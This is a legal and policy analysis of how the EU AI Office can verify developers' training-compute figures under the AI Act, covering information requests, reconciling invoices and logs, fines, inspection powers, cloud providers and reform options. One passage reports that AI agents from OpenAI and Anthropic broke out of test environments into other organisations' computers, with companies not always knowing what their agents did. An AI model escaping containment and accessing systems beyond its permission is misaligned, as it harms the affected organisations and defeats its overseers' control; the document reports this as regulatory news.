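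The AI Office has good grounds to insist on the original records if a company offers a summary instead. The company might argue that Article 91 refers to "information", but the article's title also covers documentation, and Article 101 provides for fines when a company fails to comply with a request "for a document or for information".

The word "necessary" is a more serious limit. If a company declares 3 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts that its model has systemic risk, the AI Office would struggle to justify demanding two years of job logs just to check the figure. It would have a much stronger case if the company declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP or objected to the classification. A confidentiality clause in the cloud contract should not block the request, because a private agreement does not normally override a legal duty to disclose.

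The model provider may also lack the records. If company A commissioned its model from company B, A is the model provider but B has the training logs. Article 91 does not let the Commission request them from B as a contracted developer, so A can supply only what its contract with B lets it obtain. A company that became the model provider by bringing someone else's model into the EU is in a worse position, because its only contract with the developer may be a licence.

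#### Models that are still in development

It is unclear whether the Commission can request information about a model before its release. In October 2026, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quoted a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market.

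The official was talking about security incidents, but a company could cite the statement if the AI Office asked for the compute plan of an unreleased model. The company could also argue that it is not yet the "provider" of that model. This position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which expect companies to notify before training begins. If the AI Office wants to check an early notification, it should ask for the plan in a dialogue and be ready to repeat the request formally on the day of release.

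### What to ask for

An Article 91 request must specify what information the Commission requires. The Commission can only call an answer incomplete by comparing it with the question, and a request for "evidence of training compute" would let the company choose its own evidence. A better request would name the records below, where a job scheduler is the software that assigns work to chips and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

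| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working papers for the estimate | Which work the company counted, and by what method | Whether the inputs are true |
| List of all sites, cloud accounts and contractors, with the legal entity behind each | Where the compute came from | Whether the list is complete |
| Capacity contracts and amendments | How much the company booked, and when | How much it used |
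| Itemised invoices and usage exports, by chip type | Chip-hours, from documents that the cloud provider wrote | What the chips were doing |
| Job scheduler logs | Chip-hours spent on each job | Whether the job labels are accurate |
| Training logs, with steps, tokens and speed | Number of tokens, utilisation and interruptions | Any run outside these logs |
| Configuration files and checkpoint data | Total and active parameters, number format, steps completed | Generation of training data |
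| Records of generated data, including discarded samples | Compute for private synthetic data and reinforcement learning | Data bought from another developer |
| Compute plans and budget approvals | When the company knew it would cross the threshold | The final total |
| Payments for computing capacity | Whether any invoices are missing | Work on the company's own machines |

For hardware it owns, the company can supply purchase orders for the chips and electricity bills for the building instead of invoices and contracts.

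The request should cover the whole period from the first work that counts to the latest version of the model, and it should use the definitions in the Commission's guidelines. Otherwise, a company asked about "training" might provide only its pre-training logs. The request should also require the company to write "none" where it doesn't have a requested record, so that leaving out a record it does have would require a false statement.

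The AI Office could first ask for the working papers, the list of accounts and the invoices, which would often be enough to show whether there is a problem. A second request could cover the logs.

#### Reconciling the records

These records are most useful in combination. Suppose a company declares 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and its invoices show 9.7 million H100 GPU-hours. Its job logs account for them as follows:

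- 5.0 million hours of pre-training
- 0.8 million hours of fine-tuning and private data generation
- 0.6 million hours of evaluations
- 1.4 million hours of serving customers
- 0.5 million idle hours

That adds up to 8.3 million hours, so 1.4 million are unexplained. The declared figure matches the 5.8 million hours that count. But if the unexplained hours were also spent on training at 40% utilisation, they would add 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to about 1.03 × 10^25. The AI Office could then ask the company what happened to those 1.4 million hours.

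Comparing invoices with job logs cannot reveal a cloud account that the company left out, because both sets of records would be missing. Payment records might reveal it. If the average price was €2 per GPU-hour, the 9.7 million hours cost €19.4 million. If the accounts show that the company spent €24 million on rented computing, the other €4.6 million could have bought 2.3 million more GPU-hours, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation. The company would have to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause such as storage fees or a deposit for next year.

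#### Copies from the customer's own account

Cloud customers can usually download detailed usage data from their own accounts. The AI Office could ask an employee of the model provider to export this data while an official watches by video call. The company would have less opportunity to edit the data than if it emailed a spreadsheet, but it would still choose which accounts to open.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 14 provides for companies to share information in real time or nearly so, with the Commission deciding how and for how long. This might suit a live view of a billing account while a training run is in progress. But Article 14 only governs how companies share information, so the Commission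 would still need to base the demand on Article 91 of the AI Act.

Article 14 also requires a qualified electronic signature on digital documents. The signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether someone edited an invoice before signing it.

### The first requests

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026, carried an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. She said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This supports Mätzler's date of 24 August for the requests and suggests that Mondaq's date of 29 August is a mistake.

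Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the EU's information requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A Commission spokesman confirmed the number but would not name the companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

Euractiv's report implies that all of the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright, and that some leading developers separately received questions about safety. But Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data. Her numbers fit the spokesman's total better. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had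 received questions. The Commission had not previously named any recipients, as cash.ch noted.

Euractiv reported that the safety questions included how companies prevent theft of their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. These reports do not mention training compute either. They summarise the questionnaires without reproducing them, so there may have been a question about compute, but it was evidently not a priority.

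Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office relies largely on companies' own figures to identify these models, so a company that had wrongly put its model below the threshold could have received the shorter questionnaire.

#### Whether companies have to answer

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which companies may ignore, from requests by formal decision, which are binding. Mondaq explains this distinction but treats requests to model providers as binding. Article 91 supports that view because it says the model provider "shall supply" the information, with no exception for simple requests.

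According to Euractiv, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and a company that ignores the new one risks a fine. Article 91 does not require this second request, but a checker should allow time for it.

#### Developments since August

By 9 November, the Commission had received answers from all the companies it had asked about safety and was analysing them, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during the summer in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since.

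An earlier round of requests may also have resulted from incomplete voluntary disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She added that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could also open investigations.

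The AI Office would probably get less outside help in checking compute totals than in finding out about break-ins, which victims may report and journalists write about. If a company leaves 2 × 10^24 FLOP of data generation out of its total, nobody outside the company is likely to notice.

### Evaluating the model itself

If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the Board, where the member states are represented, before evaluating on either of two grounds. The AI Office can assess compliance if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or investigate the systemic risks of a model that has systemic-risk status. Only the first ground is realistic for a model that its developer puts below the threshold, so the AI Office would have to send an information request first and explain why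 the answer was insufficient.

#### Does access extend to training clusters?

Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation lists the kinds of access that the European Commission may demand, including access to source code, model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". The list does not explicitly include training clusters or logs of past training.

"Hosting" normally means running a model so that people can use it. The chips that trained the model may already be training its successor, or the cloud provider may have rented them to someone else. Article 92 of the Act also provides for access to the model, and the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself powers beyond the Act.

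"Access" can arguably be read more broadly. The list is open-ended, and under it access may include all levels of access granted to the company's employees, some of whom can open the job scheduler and the training logs. Article 2(4) also requires access to all elements of the model that the AI Office needs for the purposes of Article 92, which include assessing compliance.

The broader reading is plausible for logs stored with the model's code and checkpoints and for a cluster where the company still runs the model, but it is weak for a cluster the company has stopped using. Even a successful demand for access to such a cluster might achieve little, because inspecting a chip today cannot show what it calculated last year. Article 91 is a safer basis for obtaining past logs, since it covers any information necessary to assess compliance.

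Article 2(3) lets the European Commission require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's own access, so that the company can't see which files a checker has opened. The article does not authorise anyone to delete old training logs, and the Commission should say so when it uses the power.

#### What the model can reveal about its compute

A checker with access to the weights can count the parameters. Suppose a company declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If the weights contain 120 billion parameters, the same number of tokens gives 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The source code can show how many parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token and which number format the training used.

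The number of tokens is harder to verify because the finished weights do not record it. Checkpoints may contain a count of training steps, which the checker can multiply by the number of tokens per step. This works only if the company has kept the checkpoints and has not edited the count.

An expert could also test the claimed utilisation by running the training code briefly on the same type of chip and measuring its speed. If the company claimed 20% and the code reached 45% in the test, that would be a reason to ask the company for an explanation. The test could not replace the original logs, however, because thousands of chips working together usually achieve lower utilisation than a small test cluster.

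The Commission may appoint independent experts for an evaluation. Under the implementing regulation, it must consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, among other ties. People who understand large training runs have often worked for the companies that carry them out, so this requirement could exclude some of the best-qualified candidates. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, which would save time.

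### What a false or missing answer can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for a company that breaks the relevant rules, ignores an information request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

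*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring information requests and refusing access. Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match those in Article 99(5), which, as Mondaq explains, covers false information given to other authorities about AI systems. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €100 million by Christoph's figures and €300 million under Article 101.

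For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. A start-up needs about 7 million H100 GPU-hours to reach the threshold at 40% utilisation, which would cost about €14 million at an assumed €2 per hour. The maximum fine for hiding the run would therefore be about the same as the cost of the run. A fine of that size might not deter a start-up that has just raised several hundred million euros.

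The Commission may also be unable to impose a penalty that grows each day a company fails to answer. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" in its sentence on how to set the amount of a penalty, but it grants only the power to impose fines and specifies no daily rate.

It is less clear whether a company risks a fine for a false statement made in a dialogue. Article 101 refers to a company that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted words could cover any false information given to the Commission, or only false answers to formal requests. To avoid a dispute over this, the AI Office should repeat the important questions from a dialogue in a formal request.

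#### Time limits

Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives the European Commission five years to fine a company. For continuing conduct, the five years start on the day the conduct ends. A failure to notify probably continues until the company notifies, although the regulation does not cover this case.

Suppose a company should have notified in October 2026 and does so in March 2028. The Commission would have five years, until March 2033. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, so a request in January 2032 would extend the deadline to January 2037. The deadline could not normally go past March 2038, ten years after the conduct ended.

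Companies usually keep invoices for years because of tax and accounting rules, but they may delete detailed job logs and utilisation measurements within months to save storage. Investigators starting work in 2031 could still find the chip-hours, but might be unable to tell which of them were used for training. The AI Office should therefore ask for logs soon after a model's release, even if it is not yet sure it will need them.

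### How far these powers go

For a known company that has kept its records, these powers should be enough to establish whether its model is above the threshold, unless the total is extremely close to 10^25. They are much more effective at exposing a false figure than an omission.

To falsify a total after a detailed request, a company would have to change its job logs, training logs and checkpoints so that they still agreed with the invoices and payments. Several engineers would probably know, and one of them might report it through the whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the tool as a secure way for people working with model providers to report violations. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false or incomplete information.

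Omitting records is far easier than falsifying them. Suppose a company discloses records for 8 × 10^24 FLOP but omits a subsidiary's cloud account, on which it used another 2 million H100 GPU-hours for training at 40% utilisation. The true total is about 1.08 × 10^25, yet every document the AI Office receives is authentic and consistent with the others. The subsidiary's payments might reveal the account, but only if the AI Office asked for the whole group's financial records. It cannot search the company's offices for the missing records, because the Act's inspection powers concern AI systems and not models as such.

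A company may also withhold records. The law firm Sorainen reports that, in a separate investigation, the Commission took the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had failed to comply with several requests, including some for specific business records. The AI Office should expect the same from some model providers, particularly if they would lose less from a fine than from handing over the records.

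None of this helps if the AI Office does not know whom to ask. The first safety requests went to about ten companies that were already known for their advanced models, and a little-known developer with a large cloud contract would not have been an obvious candidate.

Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and its unit for models with systemic risk as small. He cites a report by the civil-society organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel can advise, but the Office still needs staff to read the invoices.

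If a full check took one analyst four weeks, checking 40 models would take about three and a half working years, but the AI Office does not have to check them all equally. A company that declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts its duties has little reason to mislead the Office about whether it crossed the threshold. The analysts' time is better spent on companies that declare between about 5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, those that object to the classification, and those whose chip-hours imply an implausible utilisation.

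According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that have signed the Code of Practice, and that the others should expect more information requests. That may be sensible for safety practices, where signatories have made specific commitments. But signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a company's compute figure is right, because a signatory can leave out a cloud account as easily as anyone else.

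## What the law allows the AI Office to ask of a cloud provider

A cloud provider could often determine within a day whether a customer left an account out of its answers to the AI Office. The AI Office can ask the cloud provider, but no article of the AI Act requires a company to answer questions about someone else's training run, and the Commission cannot fine a cloud provider for not replying. Several provisions look like possible ways around this, including inspection powers that took effect in July 2026.

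### The gap in the text

Article 91, in the European Commission's online text, allows requests to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, but under Article 91(3) that request also goes to a model provider. The powers to evaluate models and impose fines also apply only to model providers. Article 52, which contains the duty to notify, does not mention the owner of the computing hardware, and no other article requires anyone to report renting out computing capacity.

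Article 25(4) comes closest to imposing a duty on suppliers. In the version introduced by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers companies that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk AI system, which is one the Act regulates heavily because of how people use it. The supplier must agree in writing with the system's provider what information and help it will give. A cloud provider might be such a supplier for software that ranks job applicants. But the agreement is with the customer and gives the AI Office no right to information. The article also covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

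Under Article 9 of the July 2026 implementing regulation, the European Commission may require the "originators" of documents in its file, including outsiders, to identify business secrets and supply a version without them. A cloud provider is arguably the originator of an invoice it wrote, so if a customer hands over that invoice and the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission could send it to the provider for this purpose. A provider that did not recognise the invoice would presumably say so, which might expose a forgery. However, this works only for documents the Commission already has, and if the provider doesn't reply, the only consequence is that the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential.

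### The inspection powers in Article 75a

The Omnibus gave the AI Office powers that would be useful for checking compute. Under the European Union's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises, copy books and data, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep its documents, which Article 91 does not expressly allow. A company that ignores a binding request risks a penalty payment of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a report on the negotiations, compares the inspection powers to those in competition law.

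But these powers concern AI systems, not models. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the component that generates its answers. Article 75a applies when the AI Office supervises the systems listed in Article 75(1). According to the European Commission's *Article 75* (2026), these are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from a company in the same group, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission's powers over models are in a separate section of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, also shows supervision of models and systems separately, even where the AI Office is responsible for both.

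The AI Office therefore has stronger powers over a developer's chatbot than over the model inside it. It could search a developer's Paris office because of a suspected breach involving the chatbot, but not because the developer left 3 million GPU-hours out of a notification.

#### Training records in a system investigation

An investigation of a chatbot would rarely justify a request for bills for training compute. The power to demand documents under Article 75a comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on checking products. That power covers documents necessary to assess "the product's compliance", and the duties that apply to a chatbot, such as telling users they are talking to a machine, do not depend on how much compute went into training.

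High-risk systems will be an exception, because Annex IV of the Act requires their technical documentation to describe the computational resources used to develop and train them. Once that duty applies, the AI Office could inspect a recruitment tool built by a model developer and have a legitimate reason to look at training compute. The developer might answer that the annex covers only the compute used to adapt the model for recruitment. Even if the AI Office won that argument, it would get the records from the developer, not the cloud provider.

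The borrowed power also covers "relevant information on the supply chain", so the AI Office might be able to make a developer name the cloud provider that runs its chatbot. That provider may well have also rented the developer the chips for training. The AI Office could then ask the developer about the provider, but it would not have the bill for the chips.

#### Premises and records abroad

Inspectors may enter premises "located in the Union of the operator concerned". A cloud provider's data centre is not normally the customer's premises, even if the customer has rented every chip in it. This is less clear if the customer leases a locked room there and installs its own machines.

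Regulation 2019/1020 is worded more broadly than Article 75a. It lets authorities enter premises that a company "uses" for its business, which could include a rented data hall. But recital 33 of the EU's amending law says that the AI Office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by relying on a related general one, so the narrower wording in Article 75a should prevail.

A document request can cover documents held anywhere in the world. A developer with headquarters in San Francisco, chips in Texas and a sales team in Dublin would have to answer a valid request even if the invoices were on an American server. An on-site inspection would be less useful, because inspectors could only visit Dublin, where the sales staff might not have access to the cloud account.

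### Can a cloud company be an operator?

The retention and inspection powers in Article 75a apply to an "operator", which the Act defines as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". Renting out chips does not put a company in any of these categories. Regulation 2019/1020 uses the broader term "economic operator", which also includes other companies with legal duties concerning a product. But the AI Act does not give a cloud provider such duties merely because a customer trains a model on its machines.

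A cloud company can still be an operator through its other activities. It is a deployer if it uses an AI system to answer support calls, and probably a distributor if it sells another company's chatbot through its online marketplace. But it is an operator only for that support tool or chatbot, so the AI Office cannot use that status to obtain the bills of a customer that trained an unrelated model.

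A distributor may fall outside the AI Office's jurisdiction. The Office's exclusive competence under Article 75 covers the system's provider, and a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A cloud company that only resells a chatbot would generally come under a national authority.

#### Help from national authorities

The AI Office might do better to go through national authorities. Under Article 75a(5), it can ask one of them to carry out "any investigation, inspection or other fact-finding measure" on its behalf, to establish whether someone has infringed "this Regulation". The national officials use their powers under national law, so if that law lets them question witnesses or third parties, they might be able to question a cloud company established in their country.

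An infringement of "this Regulation" literally includes a failure to notify under Article 52. But the whole article concerns the AI Office's work on systems, and lawmakers are unlikely to have put a new power over models in paragraph 5. The AI Office could try this route in a system investigation where training compute is relevant. In a case about a notification alone, it would risk relying on evidence that a court later excludes.

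### Using evidence from a system investigation

The AI Office may find evidence of a model's compute during a system investigation, even if it cannot open one to check that compute. Article 75a(8) limits the use of collected information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the AI Act as a whole. That limit does not stop the AI Office from using information about a chatbot to check the model inside it.

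But the rule on how information may be used does not widen the power to collect it. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for a purpose outside the inspection decision, but could open a new inquiry into something it had found by chance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), another competition case, the Court annulled later inspections because officials had been told about a separate suspicion before the first inspection and had found documents about it during that inspection, which was meant to cover something else.

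The AI Office should expect similar limits. If officials investigating a chatbot find an invoice for 9 million H100 GPU-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, they could send the model provider an Article 91 request for the invoice and the related job logs. Even though the AI Office already has a copy of the invoice, the request gives the evidence a legal basis that does not depend on the scope of the chatbot investigation. Officials should not tell inspectors beforehand to look for training invoices, and they should keep a record of how they found this one.

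### Cloud companies that develop their own models

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing capacity and also develop general-purpose models. The AI Office can send Article 91 requests to all three, but only about compliance "of the provider", which means the company receiving the request. What it can demand from each company depends on the role in which it asks:

| Role of the cloud company | What the AI Office can demand | Can it demand a customer's training records? |
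|---|---|---|
| Provider of its own model | Documentation and information about that model, under Article 91 | Only as far as necessary to check the company's own figure |
| Provider of a system built on its own model | Documents, inspections and retention of records, under Article 75a | No, unless they are relevant to that system |
| Distributor of another company's system | Generally nothing, because national authorities supervise distributors | No |
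| Owner of rented chips | Nothing | No |

For a cloud company's own model, the AI Office can ask for the same kinds of records it would want from an outside cloud provider, such as chip-hours, dates and utilisation. These records are easier to obtain, but they provide no independent check because they come from the company that wrote the notification. If the cloud business and the AI laboratory are separate companies in one group, the laboratory is the model provider and has to get the records from its sister company. The AI Office should ask for the sister company's records by name so that the laboratory cannot answer with only its own files.

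#### When a customer's hours affect the cloud company's total

Customer records can become relevant when a cloud company says that others used its chips. Suppose a cloud company declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its own model, which it trained in a data centre that supplied 12 million H100 GPU-hours over the training period. At 40% utilisation, all those hours would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company says customers used 5.7 million of the hours, leaving 6.3 million for its model. The AI Office can reasonably say that it needs proof of the customers' 5.7 million hours to assess the company's own compliance.

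The company could provide the proof with customer names removed. If the records showed that one customer had used all 5.7 million hours, the AI Office would also learn that this customer had used enough computing time for just over 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. But the AI Office asked the question to check the cloud company, so the safest course would be to treat the result as a reason for further enquiries. It would also need the customer's name, and could struggle to show that the name was necessary to verify the cloud company's own total.

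#### Shareholdings

Cloud companies have invested in some of their largest customers: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. These investments do not make a cloud company the provider of the customer's model. Article 75 treats companies in the same "undertaking" together, but companies normally belong to the same undertaking only if one exercises decisive influence over the other, which a minority stake usually doesn't give. Article 91 does not refer to undertakings.

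A cloud company that does more than invest can become a model provider, for instance if it modifies a customer's model enough to pass the one-third test and markets the result. The AI Office could then send it an Article 91 request about the modified model, including the compute used for the original as far as the company has that information.

### Powers to question third parties in other EU laws

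The Commission can question third parties when it enforces several other laws. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, the Digital Markets Act regulates very large digital companies that act as gatekeepers, and Regulation 1/2003 governs competition investigations. Their wording is much broader than that of Article 91:

| Law | Who must answer | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91(1) | The model provider | "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" |
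| Digital Services Act, Article 67(1) | The platform, and other businesses or professionals with relevant information | "may be reasonably aware of information relating to the suspected infringement" |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 21(1) | Any company or association of companies | "undertakings and associations of undertakings to provide all necessary information" |
| Regulation 1/2003, Article 18(1) | Any company or association of companies | "undertakings and associations of undertakings to provide all necessary information" |

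Under each of the other three laws, the Commission can make either a simple request or a binding one. Under the Digital Services Act, a cloud company could not refuse a binding request about a customer's suspected breach merely because the company itself was not the suspect.

A court would be unlikely to read a power over third parties into Article 91. All three laws are older than the AI Act, so its drafters had the broader wording available and chose not to use it. In the Omnibus, lawmakers adopted inspection powers resembling those in competition law, but again did not extend Article 91 to companies other than the model provider.

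#### Could the Commission use those laws instead?

The European Commission enforces all these laws, and its officials told member states in a presentation that this ensures cooperation. It does not let officials choose whichever law has the most convenient powers. A request under the Digital Services Act has to concern a suspected breach of that act, and understating a compute figure does not breach it.

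The Commission may already hold relevant cloud data from investigations under the Digital Markets Act. It opened three into cloud services on 18 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law that also describes existing policy. Two concern whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers for their cloud services, and the third concerns whether the Digital Markets Act can deal effectively with unfair practices in the sector. Investigators may well need figures on capacity and large customers.

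However, Article 36 of the Digital Markets Act restricts the use of information collected under it to the purposes of that act. Recital 32 of the European Union's Omnibus describes a similar limit for the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission may use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A cloud company willing to consent could also answer the AI Office directly.

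The Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data, lets the Commission demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need", but not for investigations of administrative offences. That exclusion almost certainly covers an investigation into whether a company should be fined for failing to notify.

### Energy reports and the proposed cloud law

Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment already report annually to a European database under the Energy Efficiency Directive. The figures include electricity and water use, but they do not identify customers or show how many chips each one rented.

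Electricity use is a poor substitute for this information. At 40% utilisation, a run of 7 million H100 GPU-hours would be enough to reach the threshold. It would use about 9.8 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, so the run would account for about 1% of its annual total, and an ordinary change in demand from other customers could hide it.

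The reports are more useful when a developer owns a small site. If the site used 5 gigawatt-hours in a year, it could have supplied about 3.6 million H100 GPU-hours on the same assumptions, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A claim to have trained a model there in a year with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be implausible. But a company trying to avoid notification would hide compute, probably at another site, and data centres outside the EU do not report to the database.

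#### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 to expand computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. Article 15 would set up a mechanism for the Commission to monitor available compute capacity, demand for data centres and the gap between them. These figures are for planning new data centres and would not necessarily show whether a particular company had rented 10,000 chips.

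Article 11 would use indicators from the existing energy reports to set sustainability requirements in special zones for data centres, so it would add no information about customers. The proposal would also create audits of cloud services, but the auditors would check "sovereignty", such as how far a foreign government could obtain data or interrupt a service. They might see a cloud company's internal systems but have no reason to add up a customer's GPU-hours.

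Publicly funded training may be an exception. Articles 8 and 9 would let the EU and member states give computing time to selected frontier AI projects. The bodies that allocate this time would know how much each project received, and the AI Office could compare that amount with a later notification. This would provide an independent figure for a few projects, but it would not include any computing time they also rented commercially.

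As it stands, the proposal would not let a checker obtain a private customer's records. Parliament and the member states can still amend it, and it would be an obvious place to add that power.

### Options for reform

Lawmakers could give the EU the means to verify compute claims, as requested in the civil-society open letter of November 2026. They could require cloud providers to report large customers, let the Commission question third parties in individual cases, or add commitments to the Code of Practice.

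#### A standing duty to report

A standing duty would require cloud providers to tell the AI Office when a customer's use exceeded a set amount. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a related scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would identify customers using very large amounts of compute and report to the government, much as banks do when they check their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which points out that cloud companies can already see chip-hours without inspecting a customer's code or data.

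The main advantage is that the AI Office would not have to suspect anyone first. If a little-known company rented 9 million GPU-hours, its name would appear in a report even if it had never notified a model. The report's date would also help to establish when the company knew it was planning a large run.

Deciding which customers cloud providers should report is hard. A customer that used fewer than about 1.4 million H100 GPU-hours could not have crossed the threshold with those hours alone, even at full theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. But just 160 chips running continuously use that many hours in a year. A reporting limit at that level would cover many businesses that only run chatbots, and the AI Office would have to sort through them.

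A limit of 7 million chip-hours, or about 800 chips running all year, would produce far fewer reports. But it would miss a customer that reached 10^25 FLOP with 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation. It would also miss one that split 8 million chip-hours equally between two cloud providers, even though the total at 40% utilisation would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office could lower the limit or add up smaller reports from different providers, but either would mean collecting more information about companies that had done nothing wrong.

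A serious objection to a central list of large compute customers is that it would reveal their expansion plans to anyone who obtained it, and it would be an obvious target for hackers. Cloud companies would also have to pay to combine accounts held by subsidiaries and resellers. The largest companies might manage the cost, since the European Commission estimates that three non-EU firms control over 70% of the European cloud market. A smaller European company could find the same work much more burdensome.

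A reporting duty for cloud providers would have to cover foreign data centres, because a model trained in Texas can go on sale in the EU. An American cloud company with European customers might accept a duty to report on its EU data centres but challenge one that covered an American customer's work in the United States. Developers could avoid the duty by buying their own chips, unless lawmakers extended it to the owners of large computing clusters.

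The United States considered both kinds of duty. Under an executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report certain large training runs by foreign customers. It later proposed that developers and owners of large computing clusters report regularly. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The second proposal would have covered companies that own their hardware, which a duty on cloud providers alone does not. In 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced bills that, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, would impose federal oversight on frontier models and the data centres that support them.

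#### A power to question third parties

A more limited reform would use the wording of the Digital Services Act to extend Article 91 to anyone in business who may have relevant information. The AI Office could then ask a named cloud provider about a named customer. It might need to make a few dozen requests a year, compared with reports on hundreds or thousands of customers under a reporting duty.

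This would also be more useful for checking hardware that developers own than a reporting duty for cloud providers would be. The AI Office could question the company that sold the chips, the contractor that installed them or the electricity supplier. Their records would be less precise than a rental bill, but a receipt for 20,000 chips would be hard to reconcile with a developer's claim to own 5,000.

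Lawmakers would have to amend Article 101 as well as Article 91, because the Commission can currently fine only model providers. Without that change, a cloud provider could ignore a formal demand without penalty. Lawmakers should also add a power to order third parties to keep records, since a cloud provider may delete detailed usage data before the AI Office knows it needs the data.

Customers may object that their cloud provider would have to disclose information they gave it in confidence. This objection is weaker than it would be against a standing duty to report, because the AI Office would need a reason to ask about each customer, and the Commission has rules for protecting business secrets in its files. Requests about work outside the EU could still conflict with foreign law. The power to request information would also do little to help the AI Office find undeclared models, unless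 it already had another reason to suspect a particular company.

#### A commitment in the Code of Practice

The fastest change would be for companies to add a commitment to the Code of Practice. Signatories could agree to name every cloud provider they used and authorise each one to answer the AI Office. Because the customer would have consented, this would solve much of the confidentiality problem. The authorisation could also cover records outside the EU. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code as model providers, so the discussions would already include cloud providers as well as their customers.

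A developer that intended to hide a model could refuse to sign, or sign and omit an account. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code more force by approving it through an implementing act, and recital 41 says that such codes have limited legal effect. The Act ties the Code to Articles 53 and 55, whereas the duty to notify is in Article 52, so the commitment would fit best with the documentation of training compute that Article 53 already requires.

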